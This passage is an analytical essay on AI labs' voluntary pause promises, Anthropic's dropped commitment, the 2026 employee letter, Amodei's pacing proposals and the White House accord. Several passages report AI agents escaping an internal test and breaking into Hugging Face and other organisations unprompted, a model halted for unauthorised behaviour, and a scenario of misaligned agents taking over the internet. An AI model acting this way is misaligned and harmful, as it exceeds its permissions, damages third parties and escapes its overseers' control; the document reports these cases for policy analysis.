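Such a promise slows development only if the dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards, so it requires longer pauses when AI improves faster. Suppose the next threshold is eight times a model's current time horizon, and the safeguards take 15 months to build. Reaching the threshold takes three doublings, or 21 months if the horizon doubles every seven months. The safeguards are then ready six months early, and the company doesn't have to pause. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the company reaches the threshold after about 11 months and has to pause for about four.

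### From evaluators to company rules

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. The team tested whether models could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. In 2023 it proposed that companies decide in advance what to do if a model passed such a test. When Anthropic published its policy that September, it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework.

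The idea suited safety advocates who thought the six-month pause had come too early, because it delayed any halt until a model was measurably dangerous. It also suited companies, which could continue developing models until then.

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success of its own example. The company probably deserves some of the credit, but the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

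In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised to publish safety policies and set their own risk thresholds. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This international commitment grew out of a proposal that a small nonprofit had made less than a year earlier.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks then served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. The American laws require developers to publish a framework but not to promise to halt.

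### How the wording changed

The 2023 wording on pausing comes from PC Gamer, and the promise about ASL-4 from Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the later wording and a log of changes.

| Version | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind |
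| September 2023 | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" |
| October 2024 | Maintains "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" |
| March 2025 | "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" before reaching level N |
| May 2025 | Thefts by sophisticated insiders no longer count among the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
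| February 2026 | On its recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

The promise to define the next level in advance became important in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested Opus 4 might help someone make something like Covid-19 or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. They included classifiers, separate AI systems that look for and block dangerous requests and answers.

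Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic treated as ASL-3. Under the 2023 wording of its policy, the company should by then have defined ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated", that its current one did set thresholds for ASL-4, and that the board had to approve any change. Obsolete replied that the thresholds were broad and lacked the promised warning tests, and that the removal of the promise was shown only in a marked-up PDF, not in the main version history.

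The change did little immediate harm, since Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 was well short of needing ASL-4. But it showed that the company could revise a promise shortly before it applied.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The company's accompanying announcement gave three reasons for the change.

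The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But a model that passes these tests may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether models could do this, and the results were ambiguous. Stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

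Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. The company had expected a model crossing a threshold to persuade officials and rivals to act together, but politicians came to care more about competitiveness.

A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. RAND had said that security good enough to stop the most capable intelligence agencies was "currently not possible".

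All of these rested on a claim about competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Kaplan said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). Scott Alexander made this argument about selective slowing in 2022, and Anthropic, a company he had worried about, had now adopted it. Anthropic admitted that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

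Uncertain test results are a weak reason to drop the promise to pause, because they support caution as much as flexibility. Anthropic itself had treated unclear results as if its model had crossed the threshold. Competition is a better reason, at least when several companies are about equally advanced, but it is less convincing for a leading company, which can delay more advanced AI by pausing.

Anthropic's new policy makes an exception for that case. If the company has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company also promises to delay if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

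A model counts as highly capable if it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the company is near or past this threshold, although METR measured from a later baseline. But with OpenAI and Google so close behind, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that it alone has such a model, so the conditions for a pause are unlikely to be met while the race is close.

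The new version added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and that outside experts review it in certain cases. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks its rivals create anyway, its board and the trust that helps choose its directors must both approve. These rules make a dangerous decision more visible but don't forbid it. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

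### The critics' answer

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also discusses how Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, helped revise the rule that safety researchers had designed. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued that if Anthropic did not even match the rules it recommends for others, its experiment in governing itself would largely have failed.

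Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, took the change as proof that safety had always been a "veneer", and said that Anthropic had focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on present harms. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* noted that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, but did not claim that one caused the other. A higher valuation still makes a pause more expensive, because investors have paid for growth.

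These objections returned in public in November. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it has itself called dangerous, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center's announcement made three charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*:

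- Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that at least 80 prominent people signed the petition at first. The total later passed 1,000. Signatories included Nate Soares and the leaders of PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who want AI to speed up cannot have the same complaint about a dropped promise to pause as those who want it to stop, but both could agree that Anthropic should not profit from a reputation for safety.

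The statement's accusation that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" fits the 2025 change better than the 2026 one, which the company announced and explained at length.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* adds that safety groups rarely criticise Anthropic because its leaders are "roughly" the field's only funder. That is wrong, since Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. The worry about independence is still reasonable, because Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders have also promised large gifts. However, one signer, Geoffrey Irving, co-founded Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds.

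The share sale went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, even if the statement put off some investors.

### When companies did hold a model back

Companies had sometimes chosen to delay a model before November 2026. The US government forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June, so that was not a voluntary delay.

| Model | Stated reason | Length | What the company delayed |
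|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | To address safety concerns | More than seven months before the general public could use a Claude model | Release |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Its hacking skills | About four months, from February to June | General release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Unclear | Release, and perhaps training |

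Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Vox reported that Anthropic at first gave access only to users it had approved. The general public got access with Claude 2 on 11 July 2023. The delay kept one chatbot off the market, but it also let OpenAI introduce the public to the technology, and its main effect may have been to make OpenAI famous instead of Anthropic.

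Anthropic had Mythos by February 2026 and announced it in April, giving access only to vetted partners. In June it released Fable 5, a version with classifiers that pass the riskiest requests to weaker models. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* notes that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and that Mythos 5 stayed restricted.

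Dario Amodei has cited the Mythos delay as one of several safety decisions that cost Anthropic a lot, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Mowshowitz agreed about the cost but thought that other considerations had forced the company to act as it did in several cases. A model that can break into computer systems could also bring lawsuits and government intervention, so a company that cared only about profit might have waited too.

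OpenAI's decision is the only one of the three that may have slowed training. The company stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The day before, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, who said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. She was answering questions about whether the companies' warnings were sincere. It is unclear how long the pause lasted or whether it involved Astra.

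None of these delays is known to have come from a written promise to pause. Anthropic held back Claude before any scaling policy existed, and it held back Mythos mostly after it dropped the promise. According to the reports about Astra, that delay came from researchers' worries, not from a threshold.

### What a voluntary promise is worth

The only penalty for a company that breaks its own scaling policy is damage to its reputation, and the company itself decides whether it has broken the policy. Fear of that damage might deter a company whose customers and staff value caution. But Anthropic raised $65 billion at more than twice its February valuation three months after it withdrew its promise to pause.

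Other voluntary rules have weakened too. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their bans on military uses of their models. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described a general retreat. An unnamed safety researcher at a leading company had predicted this in February 2024, telling Obsolete's writer that voluntary rules work until companies get close to human-level AI and competition takes over.

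Anthropic's behaviour since then is harder to explain by competition alone, and its leaders' beliefs about the danger evidently influenced it more than the promise had. During the 29 months in which it had promised to pause training if necessary, it did not pause. Nine months after dropping the promise, it chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

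A promise that depends on what rivals do should last longer than an unconditional one. In Grace's game with a 50% risk of catastrophe, each player does best by copying the other, so a player can safely offer to hold back if the rival does. Anthropic's new policy includes such an offer, but it takes effect only when the company has strong evidence about its rivals' safety measures, and companies keep most of that evidence secret. An outside inspector could supply it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic was calling for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" that the industry would use together.

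Anthropic says the old promise was still useful in one respect, because it made engineers treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, which sped up work on the classifiers. That is the company's judgement of its own policy, but it did build the classifiers, and other developers have since built similar ones.

### A halt that never came

In 2023, Anthropic adopted the rule that safety advocates wanted, and 15 other companies made similar promises in 2024. In 2026, Anthropic removed the most important part of its rule, the promise to pause.

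Governments were asking for safety policies after ChatGPT, so the leading companies would very likely have published some kind of policy even without ARC Evals and the advocates on Anthropic's staff. But those policies would probably have contained general principles instead of thresholds, and no promise to pause.

The promise had almost no effect on the speed of development. It never stopped a training run, and any release held back for safeguards was probably delayed by days or weeks. Claude and Mythos were delayed longer, but Anthropic could use both models for its own research in the meantime.

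Those delays slightly slowed the spread of AI. The promise may also have sped up AI development, if Anthropic's reputation for caution helped it recruit researchers and raise money, as the November statement alleges. Both effects are too small or too uncertain to compare.

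## The 2026 call to pace the frontier

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a company that stopped alone would only let careless rivals set the pace. Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said within hours they agreed.

### From July to September

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but the agents had gone after targets without being told to. Over the next two months, according to KTVU, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests.

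In early June, before the incident, Anthropic called for the industry to slow or suspend development, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). The idea spread after the incident. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter about pacing AI development. Around the same time, Sam Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up.

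OpenAI also stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* This may be the pause that its spokesperson mentioned in late September. Kahn (2026) had already reported a two-week training pause on 18 August, along with new security controls that OpenAI adopted because of the hack.

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that attacks like the one on Hugging Face had made agreements between American laboratories to slow down "more viable". Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* that another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before Coxon and complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Amodei published his essay four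 days after Coxon resigned.

### What the employees asked for

Signers of the July letter wanted the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the letter's own site, Pacing the Frontier (2026). News reports often overstated this as a demand to slow down, as in ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report.

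The signers reasoned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Society might then need the option to slow development. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier at once. The signers did not say what the tools should be or when anyone should use them. The tools could plausibly include ways to detect large training runs and tests of how much AI is speeding up research.

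Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* praised this restraint because it let people sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or whether it was time to slow down. Many signatories did disagree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quoted Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would design the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

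Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) gave the number of signatures on the first day, and the total later passed 1,300. Mowshowitz reproduced a count by company from that evening, which used LinkedIn for the number of employees:

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

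These are small shares, but the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Few people from xAI signed, if any. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said in its endorsement that the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not commit the company to any action in July.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for going further than the letter. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

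He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without halting training. An extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would, he thought, greatly reduce the danger. He proposed to get that time in three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess the way it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors work in a similar way.
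2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and take seriously the difficulty of checking whether everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Only the second and third would limit how fast anyone develops AI, and Anthropic could not take either alone. The second may also break antitrust law, because it requires competitors to agree to hold back their products. Amodei wanted the government to permit such agreements.

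The first step could still make the others easier, because companies can match each other's restraint only if someone can confirm it.

### The replies

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and promised to admit evaluators too. The next day he added that companies could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a law.

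Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter while founding a competitor to OpenAI, wrote "Dario is right". He had suggested in July that rivals review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and connected it to his proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models before release. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control AI.

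The companies agreed easily on that first day because nobody had specified a limit on the pace of AI development. They disagreed as soon as they discussed mechanisms. Altman preferred to start without the government, Hassabis wanted an industry body, and Amodei wanted antitrust waivers and eventually a law.

President Trump refused. In a phone call broadcast at a conference on 14 September, he told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that the danger was "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more guardrails could lose the country its lead over China, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Vice President JD Vance told Americans not to fear AI but conceded that it had risks.

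David Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That challenge is fair to any company with a long lead, but less fair to companies that are nearly level with their rivals, because one that stops alone falls behind without delaying the best models by much.

That same Monday, China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported that the state-backed Global Times had accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI, and that senior Chinese AI executives had generally not called for a slowdown. At about the same time, though, China's internet regulator updated its AI safety framework to cover the risk of losing control of AI.

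These replies are little evidence of whether China would accept a mutual slowdown, because nobody had offered it one. Amodei wanted to keep the chip export controls while he sought cooperation, which Chinese officials had an obvious reason to dislike. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's move in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments would have to be able to talk about incidents before they could agree on anything harder, though a hotline does not itself limit the pace of AI development.

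### The White House accord

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The same day, he ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The accord fits on one page. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and then describes four layers of control:

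1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also has controls to stop models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
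4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to a closing passage, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

None of these clauses limits the pace of AI development. They set no capability threshold at which a company must stop, no waiting period and no ceiling on computing power. A company that fails its audit must fix the problem but may keep training in the meantime. Each company can choose its own evaluator, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signers did not agree on a single testing method.

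The accord isn't legally enforceable either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting without signing.

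Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his first one. It includes outside evaluators, but without the employee-like access he had asked for. The companies also agreed to work on common standards, which was half of his second step, but the accord leaves out the other half, limits on the rate of progress. Its opening principle is closer to Sacks's view that each company should look after itself. However, Meta and xAI signed it, so critics have a written standard to hold them to.

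### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR's examination of Anthropic's progress shows what such access can produce. But METR began that work in August, before Amodei's essay, so the work cannot be due entirely to the September commitment.

Evaluators have received less access than was promised. Mowshowitz wrote that the companies were doing good by letting evaluators in, but were not giving them everything an employee could see, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. This limit matters most for judging pace, because the material that would best show how fast a company is moving, such as its training methods and internal productivity figures, is also what its rivals would most like to have.

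Few evaluators have the expertise and reputation for the job. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* said METR had a "monopoly on trust", and its guests doubted that the arrangement would last without legislation. An evaluator can report that a company has broken a promise but cannot stop a training run.

### Six weeks, and then 14 days

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he listed five things that he wanted Congress to require:

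- Companies assess the risks of the models they release commercially.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test and audit the models.
- Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.
- A company whose model reaches certain capability thresholds may not continue training or deploy it unless safety and security have improved to match.

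The last two would directly affect the pace of AI development. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and because he believed that AI would do a lot of good and that companies could build it safely.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, and he said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

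If Anthropic never made up the lost time, its best model's time horizon would be about 77% of what it would otherwise have been, according to the delay formula. The delay is 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei had wanted for the whole industry.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer over time. Amodei wants a law that sets it at 60 to 90 days and lets a qualified agency extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile roundup of reactions to the essay.

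A 14-day wait sets a company back by less than 14 days, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the company does in those 14 days what would have taken about nine days with the new model, so it loses about five days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 30 days. The more a new model speeds up research, the closer the loss comes to the full length of the wait, so the rule slows a company most when self-improvement is fastest.

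Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. In September he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revised the second figure to 85. Häggström allowed for six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. With the speed-up assumed above, six waits of 14 days would add up to a delay of four weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days to a delay of four to six months. Even the proposed law would therefore gain less than the year Amodei hoped for, unless the agency used its power to extend the wait.

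Others thought Amodei was asking for too much. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that the plan depends on a regulator that nobody oversees, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules.

### What the delay is worth

Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Freedom Bunker also quoted Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google had presumably begun training at least some of these models before Amodei's first essay, so the releases don't prove that it ignored him. But it has announced no delay of its own, and it is close enough to Anthropic to take the lead.

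Outsiders also have little way to verify the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pretraining. Companies often miss such dates because chips arrive late or an experiment fails, and a company could then describe an ordinary postponement as caution. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing Anthropic's earlier plans with how it used its computers, if Anthropic let them publish what they found.

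Even a genuine delay may set progress back by less than six weeks. Pretraining is only the first stage of building a model, and Anthropic's researchers can spend the time improving the algorithms and data for the January run, or developing existing models further. Anthropic would then recover some of the lost progress as soon as training began.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem worried that the delay would make Anthropic lose its position. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons.

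The delay is nevertheless a departure for Anthropic because it postpones the making of a model. The company's earlier delays had mostly kept finished models from the public, while it could still use them for research.

### Employees as a lever

When OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023, they showed how much power employees have when they act together. In 2026, some employees used that power to push for caution in three ways.

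The signers of the July letter stated a shared opinion without threatening anything, so it was easy for senior people to join and for companies to agree without changing what they were doing. The letter probably affected the signers themselves most. In Grace's game, a worried player races because the other player seems confident. Employees of each company could see from the more than a thousand names that people at the others were worried too.

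Others worked from inside AI companies. The clearest case of staff delaying a particular model came on 28 September, when OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

Safety advocates disagree about whether more people should quit, as Coxon and Benton did. Scott Alexander argued against what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He supports a global pause but expects it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he thinks the world will depend on careful people inside the leading companies, and he fears that a campaign to make them resign would remove them. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resigning in public plainly works. Coxon's post drew attention, which supports the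 second point, but it is harder to show that he changed what any company did.

Eleven days after OpenAI stopped the Astra rollout, it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. AP reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

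The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still frighten its staff by enforcing it against people who deal with outside evaluators. The case bears on Amodei's first step because evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, and they will find out less if employees think a frank conversation might get them fired. It also shows that employees' leverage depends on their numbers, because OpenAI could do without three people but could not have replaced 750 in 2023.

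### The charge of coordination

Soon after Coxon's post, right-wing commentators on X began to ask whether the call for a slowdown was a campaign. They repeatedly traced the funding of groups such as METR back to effective altruism, according to DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, a partisan account by a participant. The White House memo against the movement appeared in the same weeks.

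The most detailed case came from *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student publication. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. In the article's account, two nonprofits with ties to the movement, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the employees' letter. Researchers with similar ties at METR and Redwood Research then investigated the Hugging Face attack and published a 91-page report on 26 August. The article says Coxon then resigned with the press already prepared, and Amodei published his essay once Congress, the staff and the media were all paying attention.

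Some of the Review's claims can be checked against other accounts:

| Claim | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| The employees called on the government to slow AI down | Wrong. They asked for tools that would make slowing possible |
| 1,300 people signed on 28 July | Too high for that day, when Stan counted 1,134, though the total later passed 1,300 |
| Guidelight and Encode supported the letter | Right, according to The Business Times and The Decoder |
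| Jaan Tallinn leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | Misleading. The fund distributes his money, but Max Tegmark is the institute's president |
| Members of Congress responded within two days of OpenAI's disclosure | Right about Ted Lieu. Jay Obernolte introduced his bill that day too, but had been working on it for months |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours | Right |

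*Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters report in The Business Times from the day of the letter, named both nonprofits, so their involvement was public from the start.

The Review's most striking claims are that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, that his account was less than a week old and had no followers, and that Encode's general counsel was among three people who reposted him within 15 minutes. No other source confirms these timings. If they are right, Coxon planned his announcement with the newspaper and Encode very likely knew about it in advance, which would be good evidence of a press campaign around one resignation. People who resign in protest often arrange publicity this way, because otherwise few people would notice.

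Most of the Review's remaining evidence consists of ties: forum accounts, former jobs, donations, a marriage, a shared house and past relationships. Many of these ties are real, and the movement's money reaches several of the groups. Coefficient Giving, for example, pays for much of Redwood's work. The ties help explain why people in these organisations share concerns and can find one another quickly. They also link people who disagree in public, as Alexander and Mowshowitz do about whether employees should quit.

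Organisational help is a stronger connection. Encode had sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and the July letter needed people to draft it, collect signatures and run the website. Without Guidelight and Encode, the letter might have had fewer signatures or come out some weeks later. But the signers were professionals with well-paid jobs, and helping people express a view does not cause them to hold it.

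The Review does not prove control, because it offers no evidence that the network decided what the companies did, such as messages in which its members settled what Altman or Hassabis would endorse. Altman would be an unlikely person for effective altruists to control, since directors with ties to the movement dismissed him in 2023. The movement was also divided over publicity. Jasmine Sun, a writer who had covered the backlash against data centres, said on ChinaTalk that its more technocratic members had hesitated to talk to Bernie Sanders or the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and had debated whether a mass movement would be destructive.

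### What else could have caused it

Four other explanations don't require a hidden campaign. The order of events helps to separate them.

The main reason for the call was the automation of AI research. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, Anthropic called for an option to slow down. The July letter discussed automated research and did not mention the attack. Its organisers had probably begun collecting names before OpenAI's disclosure, since a week is a short time to recruit more than a thousand people at rival companies. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which suggests that the staff who signed were reacting to a real change.

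The incident best explains why OpenAI paused training. The company did so within weeks of the attack, before Coxon resigned and before Amodei wrote to the industry. Its agents had just broken into someone else's systems, which gave it reason to stop and look for the cause regardless of any influence from effective altruism.

Sacks favored a commercial explanation. He accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", rules that protect established companies from newer ones, and pointed out that AI companies could face huge claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Fear of lawsuits is a good reason to hold back a model and may well have influenced every company. It explains Amodei's proposals for legislation less well, because he wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability.

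The charge of capture is harder to test. A general slowdown would help the leading companies keep their positions, but it would also give laggards such as xAI time to catch up. Since both groups could benefit, self-interest does little to explain why they agreed in September and not a year earlier.

Public opinion probably mattered most to the politicians. Sun recalled that in mid-August they were talking mainly about data centres, and that anger about data centres later merged with fear of misaligned agents. By September, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. Public opinion is the most likely reason Trump went from talk of a "hoax" to a signing ceremony in fifteen days, with an election five weeks away. It would also explain why the accord contains many reassuring procedures but no restrictions.

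Coxon's influence is the most uncertain. His post drew wide attention to the subject, and Amodei may have published sooner because an employee had just accused him of gambling with people's lives. But Anthropic, Altman and the letter's signers had all taken similar positions by the end of July, so Coxon more likely affected when Amodei published and who paid attention than what Amodei thought.

Safety advocates had already founded METR, spent years arguing about self-improving AI, and developed proposals such as outside evaluation and conditional limits. So when the incident alarmed executives, they could consult these advocates and adopt their proposals.

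### One company's six weeks

The advocates got part of what they wanted. The heads of the leading companies publicly accepted that AI might be advancing too fast, but nobody has agreed to a common limit on the pace of development. Two companies agreed to give evaluators access, though less than Amodei had described. The American government did not take up the employees' request for an international effort to build tools for pacing, although the hotline with China could count as a beginning.

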